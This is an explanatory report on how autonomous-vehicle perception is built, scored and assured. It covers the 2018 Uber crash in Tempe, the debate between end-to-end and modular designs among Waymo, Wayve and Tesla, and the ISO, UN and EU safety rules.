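# Validation, Interpretability and Continual Learning in Autonomous Vehicle Perception

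## How driving perception is learned and what safety assurance means

An autonomous vehicle is a car, truck or shuttle that drives itself, usually only on certain roads and in certain weather. Before its software can choose a path, it needs a description of where pedestrians, other vehicles, signs and free road are, and how fast things are moving. The perception system produces this description from camera, lidar and radar data. Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses, and radar does the same with radio waves. Engineers now build perception systems mostly from neural networks, which learn the task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

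That makes it hard to show that perception is safe. Many safety researchers would trust it only if developers have validated it, people can interpret its internal representations, and it can keep learning without losing earlier abilities. Others would judge it by the vehicle's driving results, or add a separate safety check after the network and worry less about its internal workings.

### One frame, from sensors to objects

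Waymo is a robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project. According to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar provides precise 3D geometry, cameras read signs and traffic-light colours, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog or dust.

Detectors process a frame of this data in different ways. PointPillars is a fairly simple detector that uses only lidar, and *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), the paper that introduced Waymo's public dataset, gives typical settings for it. The lidar produces a cloud of points in space. The detector divides the ground, seen from above, into a grid of cells 0.33 m wide that extends 85 m ahead, behind and to each side. A small network condenses the points in each cell into a few numbers. The result resembles an image, so a second network, of a type common in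 image recognition, can scan it for patterns that suggest an object. This network starts from template boxes (4.73 m by 2.08 m for a vehicle, 0.9 m by 0.86 m for a pedestrian) and outputs corrections to them, such as moving a box slightly left or making it slightly longer. The detector gives each box a class, position, size, heading and confidence score.

A tracker then compares these boxes with the ones from earlier frames. If a pedestrian box appears 10 cm from where one was a tenth of a second ago, the tracker links the two and computes a speed of about 1 m/s. Flickering detections make this harder. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes objects that drop in and out of the detector's output, or whose confidence scores swing widely, over a short video in which almost nothing changes.

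The rest of the driving system uses the list of tracked objects. In the classical design that *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes, a prediction module forecasts each object's path over the next several seconds, a planning module chooses a path for the vehicle, and a control layer turns that path into steering, throttle and braking.

An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one network that goes from sensor data to a driving path or control command. When the output is wrong during training, the correction runs back through the whole network, including the layers nearest the sensors. Those layers learn whatever helps the driving and need not produce a list of objects. In practice, the label "end-to-end" covers a wide range of systems. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the term overloaded and points out that many such systems keep learned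 structure inside.

Waymo's design is a hybrid. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one component fuses data from the three sensors into objects, semantic attributes and embeddings, which are lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. During training, corrections still flow through the whole model. A second component is a vision-language model, a network that handles images and text together. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, this second component resembles what Tesla and Wayve describe, and Waymo's design differs in the sensor-fusion component.

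### Learning from labelled data

To train a detector, developers need examples labelled with the correct answers. For nuScenes, a public dataset from Boston and Singapore, annotators drew 3D boxes around objects of ten classes in two frames per second. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) gives the dataset's size as 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds, which makes roughly 40,000 labelled frames. During training, the network outputs boxes for a frame, a loss function measures how far they are from the labels, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's parameters to reduce that error. This process repeats frame by frame, without anyone writing down what defines a pedestrian.

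The loss function is only a rough proxy for safety. Abrecht and colleagues point out that a standard loss function weights all misclassifications equally, although mistaking a person for road is far worse than mistaking a bus for a truck. Wrong labels corrupt both the training and the test that should have exposed the problem.

The other weak point is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. It can happen when winter comes, a camera ages, or the company opens in a new city. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of the electric scooter, which nobody foresaw and many datasets lack. A detector would generally class its rider as a pedestrian, and a prediction module that expects walking pace would then be wrong about where the rider will be a second later.

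### Scoring a detector

A detector can miss an object or report one that isn't there. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan et al., 2026) links false alarms to phantom braking, where the vehicle brakes when there is no hazard, and missed detections to a failure to react to real hazards.

Counting either kind of error requires a rule for when a predicted box matches a true one. The usual rule is based on intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If a prediction for the 0.9 m pedestrian box from above has the right size and heading but sits 0.3 m too far forward, the boxes share 0.6 m of length and together cover 1.2 m. The IoU is then 0.5, exactly the pedestrian threshold in Waymo's dataset. The same 0.3 m error on a 4.73 m car gives an IoU of 0.88, well above the vehicle threshold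 of 0.7. With a 0.9 m error, the pedestrian boxes don't overlap at all, and the evaluation counts the pedestrian as missed even though the detector found them. *Structure Aware and Class Balanced 3D Object Detection on nuScenes Dataset* (2022) gives this as the reason why nuScenes matches boxes by the distance between their centres instead of by overlap, with thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m.

Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real object. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Both depend on how much confidence a box needs before it counts. Suppose a test contains four pedestrians and the detector outputs five boxes:

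| Confidence | Matches a pedestrian? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Each pedestrian found adds a strip 0.25 wide, so the area is 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. The fourth pedestrian, whom the detector misses, adds nothing. The original dataset paper, *nuScenes* (2019), also excludes the parts of the curve where precision or recall is below 10%, which changes the figure somewhat. Mean average precision (mAP) is the plain average of AP over classes and matching thresholds. For nuScenes, ten classes and four distance thresholds give 40 AP values to average.

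A car on the road has to use a single cut-off, which corresponds to one row of that table. At 0.5, the planner receives three real pedestrians and one false detection. Raising the cut-off to 0.85 removes the false detection but also one of the real pedestrians. AP averages over the cut-offs and ignores where the missed pedestrian stood. Under the formula that Vassilev and colleagues use, a car at 30 mph with a one-second reaction time needs about 26 m for a comfortable stop on dry asphalt and 51 m on wet. A detector that first finds a pedestrian at 40 m therefore leaves enough room for a comfortable stop on dry asphalt but not on wet, and its AP is the same in both cases.

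### Why written specifications fit badly

Safety engineering for cars developed around written requirements. Engineers state what the system must do, break that down into requirements for each component, and check that each component meets its requirements. Verification is this checking against a specification, by test or proof. Validation means gathering evidence that the system is safe enough in the conditions where people will use it. A system can pass every verification step and still be unsafe if its specification is incomplete.

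Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined how this method, which the car industry's functional-safety standard assumes, applies to a learned component. They ask how one would specify pedestrian recognition. A rule that pedestrians are upright, on two legs and moving at walking pace would exclude someone in a wheelchair or a child sitting on the kerb. Salay and colleagues cite evidence that rules capture human categories only in part and that examples have to supply the rest. On that view, learning may be the only way to build such a function.

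The training set cannot replace the missing specification. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calls it "not an adequate substitute" because a specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs, while a training set covers only the inputs it contains. Training doesn't verify the network either, because it makes the network correct on the training data by construction, within the limits of the model and the algorithm.

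Partial specifications are still possible. In an example from Salay and colleagues, if every pedestrian is under nine feet tall, software can reject taller detections as false alarms. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) adds that a pedestrian specification could cover pose, occlusion, lighting, clothing, and the range at which detection must succeed in each scenario. These details help in planning tests, but the specification remains incomplete. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports from the literature that a function cannot be fully verified unless it can be fully specified.

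End-to-end models are even harder to assure this way because they have no separate components to check. Salay and colleagues add that any internal structure people find in such a network can change arbitrarily after retraining on slightly different data.

Learning is only part of the problem, however. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that no kind of software can be completely specified for the open world, because developers cannot foresee every situation a vehicle will meet. This seems right, so going back to hand-written rules would not restore the old method.

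### What developers have to show

Nolte and colleagues adopt a definition of assurance as grounds for justified confidence that a claim holds. For safety, the claim is that there is no unreasonable risk, though some risk always remains.

Developers set out those grounds in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The stated use is largely the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which developers designed the vehicle to drive itself. A top claim about the whole vehicle depends on narrower claims, for instance that perception finds pedestrians early enough for the car to stop. Developers support these narrower claims with tests and analysis. *The missing link* (2021) develops such a case for perception components.

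For perception, validation means gathering evidence that the system is safe enough across that whole domain. Test sets, simulation and road miles can each provide some of this evidence. The main difficulty is rare situations, because any finite dataset will contain few of them.

Interpretability is how well people can tell what a network represents internally and how that leads to its output. A detector's internal activations are not designed to be readable, unlike the list of objects, positions and speeds it outputs.

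Continual learning means training a model further on new data over time while keeping what it learned before. Waymo describes a loop of this kind, in which software flags poor driving, the company retrains its models on the relevant data, and an improved version reaches the cars only after simulation and a safety review. New training can erase old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

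### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running an experimental driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

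| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object (lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown | switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
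| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Radar detected the pedestrian at about 350 feet, and the system tracked an object at her position until the impact, but it misclassified her throughout. Two design decisions turned that error into wrong path predictions. Each time the class changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history, so it treated a person walking steadily across the road as a new object with no known motion. When the class stayed the same long enough for a prediction, the software assumed the typical goal for that class, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a lane was to continue along it. It never predicted that she would cross the road. Frame-by-frame average precision would have counted a missed pedestrian and some false vehicles, but it would not have measured the loss of tracking history that made those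 errors dangerous.

A correct label might not have been enough, because the system did not assign a crossing goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing only from their observed movement, and only while their classification stayed the same. Uber's operational design domain included night driving and was limited to mapped routes, speeds up to 45 mph and most weather. The situation was not unusual for the fleet, which had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers.

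Other failures were outside perception. The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because of false alarms. After that second, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Hard braking no longer could, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

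The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors, and traced them to an inadequate safety culture. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

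Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, to allow for jaywalking, and to brake even when a crash is unavoidable. In the company's own simulation, a September 2018 version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This is evidence that the changes would have prevented this crash, but because Uber's engineers had already studied it in detail, the result is little evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar situation.

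## Three views of what makes learned perception safe enough

People who work on automated driving disagree about what they would need to know before trusting perception software on an unfamiliar road. Some want validation, readable internals and safe updating, and think none of these can replace another. Others would judge the software by its driving results. A third group would base the safety guarantee on a separate, simpler check that runs after the network. Few people hold only one of these views, and Waymo, whose dispute with its rivals became public in August 2026, draws on all three.

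### The argument for all three requirements

The argument has four steps, which come from different authors. Abrecht and colleagues at the car-parts supplier Bosch provide most of the premises in a catalogue of fourteen "safety concerns". They define a safety concern as the source of a weakness in a network, as opposed to the error that eventually results. In one of their examples, a new kind of road sign orders drivers to stop, and the concern is that the network never trained on similar signs. The network may misread the new sign, and the car may drive on. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also orders a stop, the car stops anyway and the weakness does no harm.

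| Source of the problem | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
| The open world | Nobody can specify the operational design domain in full detail; data cover it incompletely; it changes over time |
| Data | Test data leak into development; labels are poor; data carry biases; development data differ from what the vehicle's sensors deliver |
| The network | Design choices have side effects; uncertainty estimates are unreliable; small input changes can alter the output; people cannot follow how the output arises |
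| Analysis and evaluation | Intention, specification and actual behaviour diverge; scores ignore what matters for safety; behaviour in rare cases is unknown |

Only the data and network rows are specific to deep learning. Abrecht and colleagues say the other two rows apply to any component of an automated vehicle.

Developers test on a finite sample of scenes from a world with practically unlimited variety, and rare situations can together be too common to neglect. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd situation and each turns up in one scene out of 100,000. Together they make up one scene in a hundred. A random test set of 10,000 scenes would then contain about 100 odd scenes, but no example of roughly 900 of the 1,000 kinds. Abrecht and colleagues add that a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much for safety as a frequent, milder one. The test may also overstate how well the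 model handles the scenes it does include, because almost identical frames from one recording can end up in both the training and the test data.

A good score does not show why the model earned it. If nearly all the pedestrians in a dataset are on marked crossings, one network may learn what people look like while another relies on the painted stripes, and both may score the same. Abrecht and colleagues write that two networks can perform equally well by their loss functions and still have completely different, non-obvious weaknesses. They cite an experiment in which researchers overlaid a guitar on a picture of a monkey and the network then detected a person. Without knowing what a network relies on, evaluators have little beyond "mostly statistical tests of a black box".

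This troubles safety engineers, and *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) explains why. The report summarises a seminar of specialists from carmakers, suppliers, universities and public agencies. For ordinary hardware and software, engineers use fault models, which are validated theories of how things go wrong, to decide what to control and test. Nobody has a comparable theory for learned models. The report concludes that this limits learned models to functions whose failure people would accept, which would seem to exclude detecting pedestrians at 45 mph.

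Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) insist most firmly on interpretability in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*. After a systematic review of explanation methods for driving, they call such methods "an essential tool" for meeting the requirements of safe and trustworthy AI, though they don't claim that explanations are enough. They also write that automated driving cannot fully rely on black boxes, because these cannot currently be certified as safe. Their conclusion relies on general requirements from the European Commission and the US standards institute NIST, which already include transparency and explainability, so it is better evidence of what public bodies ask for than of whether explanations prevent crashes.

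The third step is that the model has to change because the world does. For example, a network that developers never updated would go on misreading electric scooters. This step slightly overstates the need for updates, since a company could also respond to a new hazard by shrinking the operational design domain or making the planner more cautious around anything unusual. But scooters are on ordinary city streets, so excluding those streets would leave a robotaxi service with few places to operate.

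Finally, each change to the model weakens the evidence gathered before it. The catalogue has no separate entry for retraining, though Abrecht and colleagues mention two ways it could backfire. Extra data for underrepresented cases may affect performance on other cases, and training a network to withstand manipulated inputs may make it worse on normal ones. If Salay and colleagues are right that retraining can change a network's internal structure arbitrarily, earlier interpretability work and test results may no longer apply. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026), an interview study, describes user trust as inherently difficult to establish when perception keeps learning and changing its behaviour. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, want the safety case to address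 from the start whether the vehicle will stay trustworthy as its environment changes. They also want people to have confidence in how it will adapt before deployment.

These steps explain why someone would refuse to trade one requirement against another. A model may score well on a test by using a shortcut that only inspecting its internals would reveal, but that inspection doesn't provide a failure rate. Both the score and the inspection go out of date unless developers can update the model without breaking it.

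The argument is weakest where it moves from unexplained scores to a need for interpretability. In the crossing example, developers could test on pedestrians away from crossings, and the score of the network that relies on stripes would drop, without anyone examining its internals. But this works only for shortcuts that somebody thinks to test. Interpretability would be justified if it exposed shortcuts that nobody had suspected, and whether current methods can do that is an empirical question.

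### The argument for judging by results

Wayve, a London company that develops driving software for carmakers, made an early case for end-to-end models. In *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle*, Hawke, E and colleagues (2021) wrote that perception algorithms were already extremely good. In their view, the bottleneck was the hand-crafted representation, the fixed set of object classes and attributes that programmers choose for perception to pass to the planner. The planner can use only what this representation contains, and it is hard to tell whether that is enough for every decision. They give the example of a pedestrian walking a bicycle, whom the chosen classes may fail to capture.

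That is almost exactly what happened in Tempe. The crash is better evidence of the problem than of the proposed solution, because Uber's fixes still relied on object classes.

Hawke and colleagues also objected to separating prediction from planning. The car's actions affect other road users, so a module that forecasts their movements without knowing the car's plan will always be somewhat wrong. They proposed replacing much of the chain with one learned driver and basing the safety argument largely on a large, constantly changing body of empirical evidence, and saw a precedent in medicine. The comparison is only partly fair, because regulators do approve drugs on trial results when the mechanism is uncertain, but a drug keeps the same composition after the trial.

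The 2021 paper left room for the other two positions by allowing for redundant, interpretable methods that catch specific failures, and for simpler systems that take over and stop the vehicle when the learned driver's uncertainty is high. It also listed interpreting failures among the unsolved challenges. If a car runs a red light, its developers need to know whether it failed to detect the light in bad weather or detected it but wrongly assigned it to another lane, because the two faults need different fixes.

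Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive and a co-author of the paper, was more combative in a November 2025 Sequoia Capital interview, *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. He called it naive to expect a complex intelligent machine to be so strictly interpretable that someone could point to the single line of code that caused an outcome. He thought the complaint about unreadable networks had been reasonable five or ten years earlier, but that good tools for understanding them now existed. In his view, systems that combine hand-written rules with a learned driver often "get the worst of both worlds" or just add cost and complexity. But he accepted that more data alone would not eliminate hallucinations, and said Wayve needs an architecture for which it can build a robust safety case.

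He criticizes a stricter demand than safety researchers usually make. Abrecht and colleagues want to understand the sources of errors well enough to argue that developers have dealt with them, which doesn't require tracing an error to a single line of code.

Wayve's most recent argument treats rare events, usually a worry about learned systems, as a reason to use such systems. According to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), Vijay Badrinarayanan, the company's vice president of AI, told Reuters that the safety logic of a pre-programmed system "becomes brittle" when something hard to predict happens. Human drivers stay safe then, he said, because they become cautious when they don't know what comes next. If nobody can foresee every situation, nobody can write rules for them all, so a network that generalises well may be safer. The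 argument depends on the network becoming cautious when it should, and Abrecht and colleagues list unreliable uncertainty estimates among their concerns for this reason.

Tesla makes a similar case. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports a post by Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI work. His examples are small value judgments, such as whether to drive around a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. Programmers would struggle to write these down, but a network can learn them from human driving. *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, by qwagrox, also quotes him calling the interface between perception, prediction and planning "ill-defined". Tesla has also built tools to inspect and test its network, including a learned simulator and a tool that reconstructs the surroundings in 3D.

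Judging learned perception by its results requires good evidence, and the end-to-end developers still have little. Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, reports the figure Tesla gave on its July 2026 earnings call. The incident count depends on what Tesla considers notable, and the distance was about one five-hundredth of what Waymo had driven without a driver. In December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, points out that it was unclear whether this included miles with a human supervisor, who would be partly responsible for a good record. The rides that Wayve (2026) began offering through Uber in London in September are supervised.

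Both companies have a financial stake in the question. Wayve has raised $2.8 billion, and its business depends on fitting one network to many makes of car in many countries. A requirement for extensive hand-built structure or local maps would make each new customer more expensive. Wayve is working towards a Nissan van in Japan, and *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* (Lambert, 2026) reports a production agreement to put its software in Mercedes cars within two years. Claims Journal reports that Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, called Wayve's system the "most advanced" but said it is hard to see how it makes decisions. Tesla has committed to cameras and a single network, and Understanding AI links part of the rise in its share price to optimism about that project.

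### The argument for a separate check

Engineers in other industries have long faced components they could not fully trust, and one solution is to add a second mechanism that is small enough to verify and can veto dangerous actions. In a car, this check might test whether the planned path leaves enough distance to stop before the nearest obstacle. If the check is sound and its veto is always final, the network can be opaque, at least for the hazards the check covers.

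Troubitsyna and colleagues give a technical reason for dividing the work this way. Participants in their seminar thought formal modelling of neural networks was unlikely to become feasible, because the inputs have too many dimensions. They saw more promise in formal models of the monitors and "safety wrappers" around a network. They favoured architectures that use safety envelopes, which are limits the vehicle may not cross, and diversity, which means components that work in different ways so that they don't all fail together.

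Bloomfield and colleagues, a team led by the safety consultancy Adelard, recommend monitors and diversity to reduce the trust that any single learned component needs. They also warn against assuming that failures are independent. If a network misses one obstacle in 1,000 and a check independently misses one in 100, both miss the same obstacle once in 100,000 cases. But fog may blind the sensors that both rely on. If the check misses half of the obstacles that the network misses, the combined rate is one in 2,000, fifty times higher.

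The idea is hardest to apply to perception. A monitor can check a planned path against the laws of motion, but to check whether the network has missed a pedestrian, it must be able to detect pedestrians itself. The seminar participants doubted that engineers could write rule-based monitors for every learned component. They also worried that monitors might constrain the vehicle too much, and they considered arbitration an open problem, meaning how to decide which is right when the monitor and the network disagree. A learned monitor might detect more, but it would make it even harder to argue that the system is safe.

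Volvo's emergency braking was a separate check of this kind. In simulation, it prevented most versions of the Tempe crash, but Uber had switched it off. Uber had also delayed its own emergency braking because of false alarms. Developers have a reason to weaken or turn off a check that intervenes too often.

Expert supporters of this view stop short of its purest form, in which nobody needs to understand the network at all. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend monitors as one part of a safety case, alongside testing and analysis of the learned components. The seminar participants added that when classical components closely guard learned ones, the vehicle loses much of the benefit of a network that can generalise.

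### The dispute of August 2026

On 26 August 2026, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, published ten lessons from the company's driverless driving. The fourth was that nobody can build trust with a black box. Waymo warned that it is hard to understand how a pure end-to-end network makes decisions. Thirumalai told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, that Waymo had tried such systems and they were "not able to meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate". He argued that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car's mistake, unlike a chatbot's, can't be fixed by refreshing the page.

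The post did not name competitors, but Axios identified Tesla, Wayve and the self-driving company Waabi as the firms pursuing end-to-end networks. Another of the post's lessons was that improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone is a "false summit". Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, considered this clearly aimed at Tesla.

Waymo's design combines readable internals with a separate check. Waymo uses its model's structured outputs, such as objects and road elements, to check correctness and safety while the car drives. An independent validation layer also reviews every path the driving model proposes. According to Understanding AI, developers can test each module on its own because they know what it should do. For instance, they can compare the objects that the sensor-fusion module reports with the objects actually present. But Waymo's validation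 layer is itself AI-based, which makes it much harder to verify than a small program with fixed rules, so it only partly fits the argument for a separate check.

Waymo also agrees with its opponents on some points. Its tenth lesson is that nothing can replace fully driverless miles, which is close to the results position. In its third, Waymo praises large models that let data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine what is relevant, which is also close to the view of Hawke and colleagues. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, conceded the main point of the 2021 paper when he told Understanding AI that nobody can simply list the variables a good driver needs. But he also called a single monolithic model "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

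The borrowing also goes the other way. Wayve's diagrams of its design include a "safety expert sub-system", and its software produces a safety map of surrounding traffic and identifies safe paths. Understanding AI suspects that Wayve and Tesla play down such structure because investors like the idea of one pure network.

Thirumalai's statement deserves some weight, because Waymo has more driverless experience than anyone else in the dispute and says it tried the alternative. But neither the post nor the interview gives figures for that comparison, and a failure at Waymo does not show that Wayve or Tesla must fail. Waymo also has as clear a stake in the dispute as they do. Axios noted that the standards Waymo wants the industry and regulators to adopt favour a company with a long head start in testing and driving data. Outside experts have been more reserved. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor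 of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that end-to-end systems should be faster to develop and deploy, but that he would not call either technology safer.

### Where the views part

Nearly everyone tests the model, monitors it and inspects its internals to some extent, but they disagree about how much of the safety case each kind of evidence can support. They differ on four main points.

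One question is whether tests and miles driven can give enough confidence. Troubitsyna and colleagues describe a method in which some companies drive a certain distance with a safety driver and no crash, use that record to justify some miles without a driver, and extend the estimate as the miles accumulate. A single crash upsets the statistics, and the company then has a motive to argue that it was a freak event or somebody else's fault. Miles driven in different weather and traffic are also hard to combine. The seminar participants proposed starting from the claims of a strong safety case and updating them with data from the fleet. The simplest version would count only crashes and other failures of the whole vehicle. A more detailed version would also record component failures and broken assumptions, which could provide evidence before a crash. People who would judge safety by results can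 accept the simple version, but the detailed one requires components that can be observed separately.

Whether a separate check can guarantee safety depends on what information it receives. If it uses the same object list as the planner, it will miss every pedestrian that perception missed. If it has its own sensors and obstacle detection, it can catch some of those errors, but it becomes a second perception system that needs its own evidence of safety. Supporters of all three requirements therefore treat a check as a way to reduce risk and still want to understand the network behind it. Kendall objects that the rules added in hybrid systems may do more harm than good. Measurements could settle much of this, especially measurements of how often the check and the network fail on the same scene.

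The disagreement over whether to examine a network's internals is partly about what counts as understanding it. Someone who judges a system by its results can value interpretability as a debugging tool, as Wayve and Tesla both do, and still deny that it belongs in the safety case. To show that it does belong there, its supporters would need cases in which an internal analysis predicted a failure that ordinary tests had missed. Troubitsyna and colleagues found no consensus on the minimum that an explanation should provide, and they noted that an engineer, an accident investigator and a member of the public would want different things from it. Without an agreed minimum, it is unclear whether a company has met a requirement that "the network must be interpretable".

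The last question is whether evidence about a model still counts after the model is updated. Companies that judge safety by miles driven need some of it to carry over, or each release would reset the count to zero. The seminar participants noted that this reasoning easily becomes selective, since a manufacturer may discount a crash because the next software build has fixed the fault. If the new build differs enough for the crash not to count, the old build's crash-free miles are in doubt too, unless the company can show that the change affected nothing else. Engineers can often show this for a hand-written rule by tracing which parts of the program use it, but this is harder for a neural network because a single round of training can adjust every parameter. In 2021 Hawke and colleagues hoped for methods that would quickly revalidate a learned driver as the evidence and the vehicle changed,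 but called this an open question.

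## What standards, regulators and engineers currently ask for

Regulators and standards bodies require or recommend validation in every major text on automated driving. They also want developers to control software changes, although few texts cover retraining specifically. They ask for much less on interpretability. The binding rules in force in late 2026 require manufacturers to explain how the system is built and why it is safe, which they can do without knowing what any layer of the network represents.

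### Industry standards

ISO 26262, the standard that Salay and colleagues examined, covers hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction. It guides development from hazard analysis to testing, and engineers who follow it should analyse the effects of a change before they make it. But if a detector misses a wheelchair user because its training data contained too few of them, it has not malfunctioned in this sense, since it is working as its developers built it.

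ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards of that kind. Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They reduce the risk from known hazards and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The electric scooter began as an unknown hazard. Once developers noticed it, they could collect data and test for it.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies both approaches to AI. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less consensus than a full ISO standard. It covers training data, testing, the safety argument and monitoring after release, and treats explainability as one property that can support the argument. The US standard UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product and lists topics the case must address, including machine learning, but sets no pass mark. An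 independent assessor reviews the case, and developers must keep it current as the product changes.

These documents are not law, but a contract or a regulator can make them binding. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) tells suppliers that they must run regression tests for every change and keep controlled records of tools and software versions, because the carmaker needs this evidence to meet its own legal duties.

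### The UN rules

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two texts on automated driving, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous systems. The forum needed two because countries regulate vehicle safety differently. In Europe and Japan, an authority approves a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator can intervene later. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, while Global Technical Regulation No. 26 suits either system.

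According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation (GTR) both apply from Level 3 upwards. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions but needs a driver who can take over on request. The manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the GTR requires evidence from simulation, track tests and real-world tests, along with a safety case and monitoring after deployment.

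According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This suits a technology that nobody can fully specify, but it leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgment. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, objected that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria. For perception, such criteria might include the distance at which a careful driver would notice a pedestrian in dark clothing at night. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft of more detailed guidance, which is meant to help manufacturers and authorities judge what evidence is enough.

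Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July 2026. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object, so the earliest possible date is the end of January 2027. The global regulation takes effect only through national law. The older UN Regulation No. 157 already covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways.

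### What the EU requires

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding EU rules for fully automated vehicles operating within a predefined area, on a fixed route between two hubs, or in a car park. These vehicles must detect and respond to other road users, including wheelchair users and people on scooters, and to obstacles such as lost cargo. The regulation's definition of operational safety explicitly includes hazards from false or missed detections.

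Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, but must use them to show that introducing the system does not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. Suppose a shuttle halves the total number of serious crashes but detects pedestrians poorly in the dark and hits them at night twice as often as human drivers do. It would meet the overall requirement but fail the scenario requirement.

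This comparison is less demanding than the UN's comparison with a careful driver, because ordinary traffic includes drunk and distracted people. A system could match the crash rate of ordinary traffic while driving worse than a sober, attentive person. The EU regulation narrows the difference a little by requiring manufacturers to take account of data on competent, careful driving where available.

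The approval authority spot-checks the safety argument and the validation plans. It also has the vehicle tested on a track and in real traffic, and simulates faults in individual units. Manufacturers may simulate scenarios that are hard to stage if they show that the results match physical tests, but simulation cannot replace the physical tests the regulation prescribes.

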